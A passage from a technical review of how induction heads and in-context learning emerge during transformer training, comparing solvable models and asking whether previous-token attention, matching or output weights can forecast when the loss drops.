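|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 3.47 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 26.2% | 11.1% | 3.42 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 27.5% | 11.6% | 3.37 |
| 75 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 28.9% | 14.6% | 3.30 |

The loss then drops sharply at around $t = 100$. By this stage, growth in each parameter steepens the gradient for the others. A larger $\beta_1$ increases $y$, and attention to the correct label depends on the size of $e^y$ relative to the contribution of the 16 other tokens in the sequence. This attention barely changes while $e^y$ is close to 1, but rises steeply as $e^y$ approaches 16. Reddy describes this as a cliff in the loss landscape, which the slow growth of $\xi$ moves the network towards.

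Previous-token attention may have looked like a coincident indicator because its early growth is small. In the table, it has gained only half a percentage point halfway to the transition, which would be easy to miss in a noisy training run. Context-label probability has gained 2.5 points by then and rises steadily. The dates apply only to this simplified model, because the full network learns much more than three numbers.

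The equations also account for the failures at $L = N$. The gradient for $\xi$ is now zero at the start, like the other two, and the starting point is a saddle. Close to it, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N(N+1)(2N+1)}\,\xi\alpha.$$

The loss falls if $\xi$ and $\alpha$ are both positive, which leads to the in-context solution. It also falls if both are negative, so that the target attends less to the correct label and the classifier favours the labels that receive the least attention, but this leads to the worse solution. Small differences near the starting point determine which solution a run reaches, and even the successful runs take much longer because the slope of the loss is so shallow.

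### Turning the slow growth into a forecast

If the classifier's slow growth brings on the transition, its progress should be a leading indicator. In the simplified model, an alarm set at $\xi = 2.2$ would go off about halfway to the transition. But $\xi$ rises almost in a straight line, so its value and growth rate alone don't show when the transition will happen. To forecast that, researchers would also need either accurate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$, which are tiny for most of the plateau, or a threshold from earlier runs.

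A threshold from earlier runs might not carry over to a different task. With 16 labels instead of 32 and the same eight items, the initial gradient is $8/(16 \times 17)$, or about 0.029, so $\xi$ starts to grow a third more slowly. The starting weights also matter. Nguyen and Reddy found that the time to in-context learning in their one-layer transformer depends exponentially on the initial strength of attention, which produces a long tail of late runs. A forecast based only on the training settings would predict the same onset time for all of these runs, but one that uses a measurement from inside the network could in principle be more accurate.

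In the full network, no single number corresponds to $\xi$ because the classifier has three layers. Context-label probability is the nearest substitute. Reddy also points out that the slow phase may not exist in language models with weight tying, which use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. Weight tying could make $\xi$ large from the start, so these models might form the induction circuit without any early signal to detect.

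In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a different limitation of previous-token attention in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where each state depends only on the one before. The network could either estimate a chain's rules from the context, which also works for new chains, or identify which training chain the context came from and use its memorised rules.

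Attention to the previous state rose sharply both in networks that formed an induction head and in those that recalled memorised chains, because both methods use pairs of neighbouring states. Only the second layer showed whether a network had formed an induction head, so previous-token attention alone would have given a false alarm for the networks that memorised. Among 64 networks trained on about 94 chains with settings that differed only in the random seed, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

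### Several phases in in-context meta-learning

In Reddy's task, the correct label is always in the context. But a model often has to infer from the examples what kind of answer is needed, then produce one that isn't in the context. For example, "France" should lead to "Paris" after a list of countries and capitals, but to "French" after countries and languages. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) call this in-context meta-learning in *Beyond Induction Heads*, and adapt Reddy's task to study it.

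Each item had a different label under each of three tasks. All the examples in a sequence followed the same task, and they did not have to include the target item. The network had to identify the task from four examples and then recall the target's label under that task. It again had two attention layers, with one head per layer in the main experiments.

Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention pattern changed at each one:

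- In phase 1, the target attended mainly to itself in both layers and ignored the context. The network had memorised the possible labels but couldn't tell which task applied, so its accuracy was 30–40%.
- In phase 2, the target attended to the context labels in layer 1 and to itself in layer 2. Accuracy rose to about 75%.
- In phase 3, each label attended to its own item in layer 1, and the target attended to the labels in layer 2. The network could now use the pairing of items and labels, and its accuracy reached 100%.

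It may seem odd that labels are useful without the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explained this with a simpler version that has two tasks and a different label for every class. The target then has two possible answers. If one of them appears in the context, it already belongs to another item, so the other answer must be right. With $K$ classes and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between the two. Its accuracy is therefore

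$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32. Networks that could use only the phase 2 circuit matched these predictions almost exactly.

Minegishi and colleagues tracked the target's attention to itself, its attention to the labels, and each label's attention to the item before it. Only some of Reddy's four measures have a counterpart here:

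| Measure | Reddy's task | In-context meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention, layer 1 | Changes at the transition | Changes at the start of phase 3 |
| Correct-label attention, layer 2 | Changes at the transition | Doesn't apply when the correct label is absent |
| Label attention, layer 2 | Rises during the slow phase | Changes at the start of phase 3 |
| Context-label probability | Rises during the slow phase | Can point the wrong way |

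Context-label probability can fall, rather than rise, as a network learns to use the context, because a label's presence there may rule it out as the answer. In the simplified version with two tasks, the correct label is never in the context, so this probability should fall. Label attention in layer 2 also no longer changed before accuracy, but at about the same time. Label attention in layer 1 did rise earlier, at the start of phase 2, but Reddy's measure covers only layer 2.

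A network in phase 2 already uses its context to make better predictions, so it is already learning in context. Previous-token attention rises only when phase 3 begins, so it can't warn of phase 2. Minegishi and colleagues detected phase 2 with another measure, the network's accuracy when the labels were shuffled among the examples. This accuracy still rose in phase 2, as expected if the network was using the labels and ignoring the items they were paired with.

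The start of phase 2 might serve as a warning of phase 3 under the default settings, where phase 2 came first, but this order doesn't hold in general. In a standard transformer with MLPs, the label pattern was also visible first, at 50,000 steps, and the label-to-item pattern at 400,000. With 128 or 256 classes, however, the network went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, and with 16 or more examples in the context, accuracy rose in a single phase. With one task and a guaranteed match in the context, there was a single transition, as in Reddy's task.

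The final circuit works without the earlier ones. When Minegishi and colleagues built the phase 3 attention pattern into a network from the start, accuracy reached 100% almost immediately. But they had removed the alternatives, so this doesn't show how easily an ordinary network would learn the pattern without passing through the earlier phases.

With more than one attention head, the jumps in accuracy largely disappeared. In a network with two heads per layer, one pair kept attending to the target itself, while the other briefly resembled phase 2 at around 30,000 training steps and then developed the phase 3 pattern. Accuracy rose smoothly throughout these changes. Monitoring individual heads could still detect them, but the measured onset would depend heavily on the accuracy threshold researchers chose.

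## Whether previous-token attention is learned first or last in solvable models

In Reddy's simplified model, attention to the previous token grew last, after the classifier and the second layer, even though the induction head depends on it. That dependence makes it the most obvious quantity to watch for an early warning. Its place in the order varies among other solvable models, and in some of them the researchers set the order themselves by training one layer at a time.

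### From thousands of weights to 19 numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich, gives the most detailed account. It analyses a matching task similar to Reddy's. Each sequence again contains $N$ pairs of an item $a_i$ and its label $b_i$, followed by a query $a_q$ that repeats one of the items, and the network has to output the label $b_q$. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network cannot solve the task by memorising pairs. Each pair also has a random position vector $p_i$. The item carries $p_i$ and the label carries $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of the vector, so the first layer can connect a label to its item by learning the swap. The loss is the squared distance between $b_q$ and the output at the final position.

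The network has two attention layers and a linear output layer. To keep the mathematics manageable, each attention layer uses one matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. For vectors of dimension $D$, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D = 32$.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, for any $D$ and $N$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the exact average gradient over all possible sequences. It also assumes that a sequence's probability stays the same when all the items and labels are rotated together, or when all the position vectors are rotated.

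The argument runs as follows. Let $G$ be the average gradient for a block of weights that connects items and labels with each other. Rotating the items and labels by a matrix $E$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must also leave $G$ unchanged. But the rotation turns the gradient into $E^\top G E$, and therefore

$$G = E^\top G E \quad \text{for every } E.$$

If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, this equation requires the off-diagonal entries in that row and column of $G$ to be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, their diagonal entries must be equal. $G$ is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, so a single number describes the whole block. Blocks that connect items or labels with positions must be zero, because the two kinds of vector can rotate independently. Blocks that connect positions with positions need two numbers, one for the identity and one for $M$.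 In total, the first layer needs three numbers, the second 12 and the output layer four. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and the gradient preserves it, so they keep it throughout training. Networks that Muşat and colleagues trained on ordinary random batches developed the same structure, apart from some noise.

The three numbers that form the induction head each control one part of the circuit:

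- $\alpha$ is the strength of previous-token attention, with which each label attends to its item in layer 1.
- $\beta$ is the strength of matching, with which the query attends in layer 2 to positions that hold a copy of the same item.
- $\gamma$ is the strength of the output, with which the network passes on what layer 2 has retrieved.

These correspond to the three parameters of Reddy's nested logits. Reddy's $\beta_1$ is $\alpha$ here, Reddy's $\alpha$ is $\beta$, and Reddy's $\xi$ is $\gamma$.

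### The order of emergence

To find out when each parameter grows, Muşat and colleagues added several assumptions:

- The other 16 parameters stay at zero.
- Training follows gradient flow, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all start at zero.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, which requires $D \geq 2N$.
- The query always repeats the last item, so the correct label is always $b_N$.
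- No position attends to itself.

The network can't exploit the answer's fixed position, because the position vectors are random and don't indicate where a token is in the sequence. But fixing the position greatly simplifies the equations. Only the correct label is between the last item and the query, so only that label can receive information about the item in layer 1.

The correct label attends to its item with weight

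$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}.$$

In layer 2, the query gives this label a score of $\beta a$ and every other token a score of zero. With $s = e^{\beta a}$ and $r = s + 2N - 1$, the query's attention to the correct label is $s/r$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma^2\,\frac{s^2 + 2N - 1}{r^2} - 2\gamma\,\frac{s}{r} + 1.$$

Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{2s}{r} - 2\gamma\,\frac{s^2 + 2N - 1}{r^2}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{2(2N-1)\,s\,a\,\gamma}{r^2}\left(1 - \frac{\gamma(s-1)}{r}\right), \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta(1-a)\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

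At the start, only $\gamma$ has a nonzero gradient, equal to $1/N$. Untrained attention returns the average of all the items and labels in the context. This average includes the right answer, so passing some of it on reduces the loss slightly. Once $\gamma$ is positive, $\beta$ can grow too. The untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over earlier tokens, so the correct label already contains a small component of its item, which the second layer can match. But this component has a strength of only about $1/(2N)$, and $\beta$ grows at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$. The gradient for $\alpha$ contains $\beta$ as a factor, so $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\beta$ until $\beta$ exceeds 1, and soon afterwards it grows faster.

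Muşat and colleagues count a parameter as having emerged when it first reaches 1/2. Their theorem states that the order is always $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, and that the times $T$ grow with the number of pairs as

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

where $\Theta$ means growth in proportion, up to constant factors, when $N$ is large. The time until all three have emerged is therefore quadratic in the number of pairs, so a context with twice as many pairs takes roughly four times as long.

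The theorem leaves out the constants, but they follow from the same equations. For large $N$, $\alpha$ is close to $\beta^2/2$ on the plateau, and the time at which $\beta$ reaches a given value is approximately

$$t \approx 2N^2 \int_0^{\beta} e^{-u^2/2}\,du.$$

By this estimate, $\beta$ emerges at about $0.96N^2$ and $\alpha$ at about $1.7N^2$. The integral can't exceed $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, however large $\beta$ becomes, so the plateau ends at about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2$, or $2.5N^2$.

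For 16 pairs, solving the full equations numerically gives approximately these values:

| Time $t$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Previous-token attention $a$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.2% | 0.977 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 3.6% | 0.968 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.965 |
| 590 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 13% | 0.95 |
| 625 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 60% | 0.5 |

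Muşat and colleagues say that in-context learning has emerged once all three parameters have reached 1/2, which happens here at $t = 450$. The loss has hardly moved by then, and previous-token attention has risen by only two percentage points. If the onset is instead defined as the point where the loss has halved, at about $t = 625$, then $\alpha$ passing 1/2 gives early warning of it, even though $\alpha$ is the last parameter to emerge.

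The warning is only useful if researchers can detect such small changes. Previous-token attention reaches 10% at about $t = 565$, some 60 time units before the loss halves. It reaches 30% less than 10 units before the loss halves, when the loss has already begun to fall. A threshold high enough to stand out clearly from noise would make previous-token attention look like a coincident indicator, much as it did in Reddy's full network.

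The matching parameter gives earlier warning, since it reaches 1/2 at $t = 260$. But this change is almost invisible in the attention pattern, where the query's attention to the correct label rises only from 3.1% to 3.2%, so researchers would have to read the weights directly to see it. The closest counterpart of $\beta$ in an ordinary transformer is K-composition.

None of these measures improves the forecast within the model. Every run starts from zero and follows exact gradients, so $N$ alone determines when the onset occurs.

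Muşat and colleagues checked the theorem by training the three parameters for a range of context lengths, on inputs that satisfied its assumptions. The parameters emerged in the predicted order, and the total time approached a quadratic curve. They used a threshold of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which separates the two more clearly than 1/2. The result confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence about ordinary transformers because the other weights could not change. They also trained a more standard attention-only transformer from random starting weights, with eight pairs per sequence. Its finished weights had the same three-part structure, but they don't show the order in which the parts developed.

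### Output associations before attention

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) found the same order in a more text-like task. In its 256-character sequences, most characters followed each other with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, but each of a few trigger characters was always followed by a particular output character. The outputs changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could learn them only from the context. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted its output with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

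To follow the parts of the circuit separately, Bietti and colleagues froze most of a simplified network at random values. In the attention layers, they trained only three matrices: the output matrix of layer 2, the key matrix of layer 2 (which does the matching) and the key matrix of layer 1 (which produces previous-token attention). They tracked each matrix with a recall score, the share of desired associations for which it ranks the right partner highest. For previous-token attention, the score is the share of positions that match most strongly with the position just before them.

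They then counted the loss only on the outputs of repeated triggers, and kept some of the matrices frozen for the first 300 steps:

- The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been free to learn.
- The output matrix learned the correct associations by itself, while attention was still spread evenly, although the network's accuracy stayed low.
- The layer 2 key matrix learned more easily with layer 1 frozen than the other way round, but learning both together seemed to help.

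The output matrix can be learned first for the same reason as $\gamma$ in the previous model. The right output is always somewhere in the context, so even an average over the whole context contains useful information about it.

Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the circuit, first training the output matrix, then the layer 2 keys, then the layer 1 keys. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses the same sequence. Both proofs fix this order in the training schedule, so they show that it can build the circuit, but not that a network would follow it without that schedule. The freezing experiments are better evidence of the order because they show what each matrix can learn without the others.

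When Bietti and colleagues trained the whole network at once and computed the loss on all characters, the network first learned which characters commonly follow each other. Recall in the output matrix also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only slightly at that point, and the full mechanism took longer to learn. Output recall is therefore a possible early signal in this model, although later in training it fell slightly, when the output matrix and the feed-forward layer began to compete.

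Previous-token attention developed much sooner at early positions than at late ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because the circuit needs to find only the first appearance of each trigger, which is usually near the beginning of the sequence. Averaging over all positions would dilute this early growth, so a previous-token score restricted to the first part of the context might give earlier warning.

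### One task, two orders

Two other studies found opposite learning orders on essentially the same task. Each sequence comes from a new random Markov chain, and the network has to estimate from the context which state is likely to follow the current one. The solution is a variant of the induction head that averages over all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved a theorem in which the first layer is learned before the second. It covers any task where each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token. They fixed the output layer in its final form, started first-layer attention at zero and gave second-layer matching a small positive strength $\beta_0$. They then trained the first layer alone, followed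 by the second layer alone, so the training schedule determined that previous-token attention came first.

The theorem's main contribution is to explain how the first layer finds the right token. For a token at position $i$, the gradient for attending to position $j$ depends on

$$\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, g_{ij},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $T$ is the length of the sequence and $g_{ij}$ measures how useful $j$ would be. For the parent, $g_{ij}$ equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is smaller for all other tokens, because any influence they have on token $i$ must pass through the parent.

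For example, suppose a chain has two states, and half of the sequences repeat the current state with probability 0.9 while the other half repeat it with probability 0.1. The correlation between neighbouring states is then $\lambda = 0.8$ in the first half and $\lambda = -0.8$ in the second, and the usefulness of looking back $d$ tokens is the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$. This is 0.64 for the previous token and 0.41 for the token three places back. It is zero for the current token and the token two places back, because the positive and negative cases cancel.

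During the first stage, the second layer still attends almost evenly to the whole context, so the loss hardly falls while previous-token attention rises to nearly 100%. Previous-token attention is a very clear leading indicator here, but only because the schedule kept the second layer from growing. Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights of several two-layer transformers together. The finished weights matched the theory, but this comparison again doesn't show whether previous-token attention was learned first.

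In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained both layers together and found that the second layer learned first. In their simplified model, the first layer has one weight for each distance it can look back, and the second layer has a matrix for matching. All the entries start equal. After one gradient step on chains with two states, the matching matrix begins to favour exact matches, while the first layer shifts most towards the current token and gains nothing specific to the previous one. The previous token becomes dominant only after the second step.

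This result covers only two steps from one particular starting point. To prove that two steps can reach the full solution, Edelman and colleagues had to switch to harder training examples for the second. They also looked for the same order in ordinary two-layer transformers, and acknowledge that the evidence there is less clear.

The full transformers did go through distinct phases. They first predicted all states with equal probability, then predicted each state according to how often it had occurred in the context (a unigram strategy), and finally switched abruptly to the correct strategy, which uses pairs of neighbouring states (bigrams). The loss fell quickly at each change, with a long plateau in between. In the simplified model, the unigram strategy corresponds to a first layer that attends to the current token and a second layer that treats all tokens alike. During this plateau, attending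 to the current token therefore lowers the loss, even though the bigram strategy needs the first layer to attend to the previous token.

In line with this, transformers learned much faster on chains where unigrams carried no information. In the tasks of Reddy and of Nguyen and Reddy, a simple statistical clue instead sped up learning, plausibly because it helped the output side of the network to develop, whereas the unigram strategy mainly draws the first layer towards the current token.

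Edelman and colleagues found another possible warning sign. Shortly before the second drop in loss, the first layer of a full transformer began to attend more to tokens at odd distances (one, three or five places back), although only the previous token is useful. The same alternation appears in the two-state example above. This pattern is more distinctive than a general rise in previous-token attention, but they didn't measure its lead time, and it may depend on the special structure of Markov chains.

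### What decides the order

The gradient for one part of the circuit is usually multiplied by the strengths of the other parts, as in Reddy's nested logits, so if everything starts at zero, only the output can grow at first. Nichani and colleagues instead started with a finished output layer and some matching, which gave the first layer a gradient from the beginning.

The equations of Muşat and colleagues show that a different start can change the order even without a schedule. If matching begins at $\beta_0$ instead of zero, then for large $N$

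$$\alpha \approx \frac{\beta^2 - \beta_0^2}{2}$$

on the plateau. With $\beta_0 = 2$, previous-token attention reaches 1/2 when $\beta$ has grown only from 2 to 2.24. It would then be the first part of the circuit to change noticeably after the output. Ordinary transformers start from random weights, so none of the gradients is exactly zero, and the order could depend on the scale of those weights in each layer.

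The order also depends on whether previous-token attention is useful for anything else. In these tasks, it helps only in combination with matching. Bietti and colleagues, for example, generated background text in which each character depends only on the one before it, so given the current character, the previous one doesn't help predict the next. In real language, the word after "of" is much more likely to be "America" if the word before "of" was "States". A head that attends to the previous token can therefore reduce a language model's loss before any induction head exists. None of these models includes this benefit, which is the main reason to doubt that their order carries over to language models.

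The positions that count towards the loss affect what the network learns first. Muşat and colleagues and Nichani and colleagues counted only the final prediction, so their networks had no other predictions to improve. When the loss covered every position, Bietti and colleagues' networks first learned common character pairs, and Edelman and colleagues' networks first learned unigrams. Both are signs of progress that appear before the induction circuit, but neither involves previous-token attention.

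| Model | Order of learning | Where the order comes from | Implied early signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Classifier, matching, previous-token attention | Joint training from zero | Growth of the classifier |
| Muşat and colleagues | Output, matching, previous-token attention | Joint training of three parameters from zero | Output, then matching weights |
| Bietti and colleagues | Output, matching, previous-token attention | A schedule in the proof, with support from freezing experiments | Recall in the output matrix |
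| Nichani and colleagues | Previous-token attention, matching | A schedule, with the output fixed | Previous-token attention |
| Edelman and colleagues | Matching, previous-token attention | Two steps of joint training in a simplified model | Matching weights, then attention at odd distances |

### A transition in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about early warnings. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, they argue that in networks with ordinary softmax attention, copying appears without any precursor and is "intrinsically unpredictable" from observable quantities. Their model contains only the first half of the induction circuit, a single attention layer whose task is to output the previous token at every position. Because this task rewards previous-token attention directly, the model can't show which layer learns first.

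The theory is Bayesian and gives the probability of every possible attention pattern, given a training set of $P$ sequences and a prior distribution over the weights. Lavie and colleagues reduced the problem to a competition between two patterns, uniform attention and attention to the previous token. With softmax attention, each pattern corresponds to a separate peak in probability. In their main example, the previous-token peak becomes the higher one at about 300 sequences, and the most probable pattern jumps from uniform to previous-token attention. The number of sequences needed for this jump grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$, where $L$ is the sequence length.

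The change is more gradual with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Uniform attention develops continuously somewhere between 20 and 100 training sequences, and copying slowly replaces it as the training set grows further. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched both predictions.

However, the horizontal axis in these results is training-set size, not training time. Each point represents separate networks trained to completion on a fixed set of sequences. The jump means that networks learn to copy only when the number of training sequences exceeds a threshold. It doesn't show how quickly previous-token attention develops within a single run, so it provides no lead time for a forecast. A network with 800 training sequences could still acquire the copying pattern gradually.

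The theory describes networks that have converged on a fixed training set. In language-model training, each step usually uses new text, so the amount of data grows with the number of steps, and the model moves on to new text long before it could converge. The lack of a precursor matters more when researchers train networks on small datasets and try to extrapolate to larger ones. Just below the critical dataset size, the fully trained networks would show no sign that slightly more data would produce copying.

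Lavie and colleagues also point out that a precise formula for the emergence time, like that of Muşat and colleagues, doesn't show whether the change is a true phase transition or is rapid but continuous. This is correct, but a lead time depends only on when the measure and the loss change. In the 16-pair example, the matching parameter passes 1/2 about 40% of the way to the onset, whether or not the drop in loss that follows is a phase transition.

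## Weight growth during a loss plateau

In the solvable induction models, the gradient for each part of the circuit contains the strengths of the other parts as factors. A model with two or three weights has the same property, and its equations show how much can be inferred from the weights during the plateau about when the transition will occur.

### Two multiplied weights

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, and gradient flow gives

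$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ then obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u).$$

While $u$ is small, the right-hand side is close to $2u$, so $u$ grows exponentially. The loss depends on $(1-u)^2$, which stays close to 1 until $u$ is a sizeable fraction of its final value. If both weights start at 0.01, then $u$ starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at $t = 4.6$. At $t = 2.3$, $u$ has grown a hundredfold, to about 0.01, while the loss has fallen by only 2%.

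The time left until $u$ reaches one half is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-u}{u} \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{u}.$$

A single accurate measurement of $u$ on the plateau is therefore enough to date the drop, provided that the rate of growth is known.

### Three multiplied weights

If the output is instead the product of three weights, all equal to $w$, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2(1-w^3).$$

Early in training this rate is close to $w^2$, so $1/w$ falls by one unit per unit of time, and the time left in the plateau is about $1/w$. When the weights start at 0.01, as before, the product reaches one half at about $t = 99$ instead of 4.6. The parity network of Barak and colleagues follows the same growth law when $k = 3$.

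Most of the growth comes at the end of the plateau. At $t = 50$, each weight has doubled to 0.02, and the loss has fallen by less than 0.002%. At $t = 90$, the weights are 0.1 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. Growth from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 90% of the plateau with three weights, compared with half of it with two.

### Dating the drop from plateau data

A forecaster can estimate when the loss will drop by measuring a weight twice during the plateau and extending a straight line through the two points. For two multiplied weights, the line should go through the values of $\log w$, and the drop comes approximately when the line reaches $w = 1$. For three, it should go through the values of $1/w$, and the drop comes approximately when the line reaches zero. The table applies both methods to both cases.

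| | First measurement | Second measurement | Date from $\log w$ | Date from $1/w$ | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights | 0.027 at $t = 1$ | 0.074 at $t = 2$ | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Three weights | 0.0167 at $t = 40$ | 0.0200 at $t = 50$ | 265 | 100 | 99 |

Each method works for its own case but fails badly for the other. With three weights, the line through $\log w$ puts the date far too late, because $\log w$ grows at rate $w$, which keeps rising. A line with the current slope overestimates the remaining time by a factor of about $\ln(1/w)$, which is 3.9 at $w = 0.02$ and 2.3 at $w = 0.1$.

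A third measurement can in principle show which law applies, because exponential growth multiplies the weight by the same factor in each equal interval, whereas with three weights the factor rises. Early on, though, it rises only slightly. The weight grows by 17% between $t = 30$ and $t = 40$ and by 20% between $t = 40$ and $t = 50$, so measurement errors of a few per cent could hide the difference. Working out the law from the architecture or from earlier runs is safer.

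How the weights grow during a plateau depends on how many of the multiplied weights start small. If one of three weights starts near 1 and the other two start small, those two grow roughly exponentially, as they would in a product of only two weights.

### Linear attention with one drop or several

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found both growth laws in a network that learns in context, a single attention layer without the softmax. Each training sequence contains $N$ pairs of an input $x_n$ and an output $y_n$, followed by a query $x_q$. Each input is a list of $D$ random numbers, and its output is $y_n = c \cdot x_n$. The vector $c$ is new in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the pairs to predict the query's output $y_q$.

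In the first version, each head $i$ has one value weight $v_i$ and a single matrix $U_i$ in place of separate keys and queries. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i v_i\, m^\top U_i\, x_q, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n.$$

Here the network multiplies two trained quantities, and from small initial weights its loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. When the input's components are independent and have variance 1, the sum $s = \sum_i v_i^2$ obeys

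$$\tau\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\left(\sqrt{D} - \left(1 + \frac{1+D}{N}\right)s\right),$$

where the learning rate sets the time constant $\tau$. This is the two-weight law with different constants. For inputs with any covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the plateau lasts approximately

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert_F}\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}},$$

where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial norm of a layer's weights.

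The second version has a separate key vector $k_i$ and query vector $q_i$ in each head, which is closer to an ordinary transformer:

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i v_i\, m^\top k_i\, q_i^\top x_q.$$

The network now multiplies three trained quantities, and the loss falls in $D$ separate drops. At each drop, the weights of one more head grow and align with a principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. If $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction, Zhang and colleagues approximate the head's growth by

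$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1 + \text{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5,$$

where $\text{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance. While $v$ is small, only the first term matters, so the time left is about $\tau/(\lambda^2 v)$.

Simulations to test this used four-dimensional inputs with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 pairs per sequence. The loss formula gives four plateaus, at 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. The simulated loss curves matched these levels well, and the measured value weights closely followed the growth equation. Starting from the same size, a head takes 16 times as long to learn the fourth direction as the first, because the time is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction.

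In-context learning begins at the first drop in loss and improves at each later one, so the growth of one head predicts only one drop. If researchers define onset as a loss below 0.5, for example, they have to track the second head, because a forecast based on the first would be one plateau too early.

Real attention heads have keys and queries with more than one dimension. With eight-dimensional inputs, Zhang and colleagues saw eight conspicuous plateaus when keys and queries had one dimension, four when they had two, and two when they had four. The key and query pairs in a head share one value weight, so once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs escape much sooner. Their early growth is roughly exponential because only the key and query weights are still small. A forecaster would have to switch from one growth law to the other within a single training run.

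Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with softmax attention. Again, the loss dropped once with merged keys and queries, and several times with separate one-dimensional ones. However, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports similar training dynamics for merged and separate matrices when training data were scarce. This result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' count of factors, because the merged model in that comparison has no value weights and so doesn't multiply any weights together.

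### How the starting weights affect the date

The initial scale of the weights affects the plateau's length much more when keys and queries are separate than when they are merged. With merged keys and queries, the length depends on $\ln(1/w_{\text{init}})$. For $D = 4$, $N = 31$ and inputs of variance 1, the solution above gives a plateau of about $3.6\tau$ when $w_{\text{init}} = 10^{-3}$ and about $7.0\tau$, roughly twice as long, when $w_{\text{init}} = 10^{-6}$. With separate keys and queries, the length of the first plateau is roughly proportional to $1/w_{\text{init}}$, so halving the initial weights roughly doubles it.

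When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the initial weights in either version, every plateau became shorter. At the largest scales, the loss fell smoothly from the start, so there was no plateau whose end an indicator could forecast. They note that practical networks often start between the small and large extremes, and that loss curves at intermediate scales resemble the curves of language models as induction heads form. The formulas for small initial weights may therefore only partly describe these models.

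The growth law also determines how much measuring the weights can improve on predicting the same onset time for every run. Suppose the relevant starting weight is twice as large in one run as in another because their random seeds differ. In the two-factor case, with a typical starting weight of 0.001, the larger weight shortens the wait by about 10%, since $\ln 2/\ln 1000 \approx 0.1$. In the three-factor case, it halves the wait. If seeds differ this much, the average onset time of earlier runs would be a fairly accurate prediction in the two-factor case but a poor one in the three-factor case, so measuring the weights would be more useful there.

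### A plateau before sparse attention

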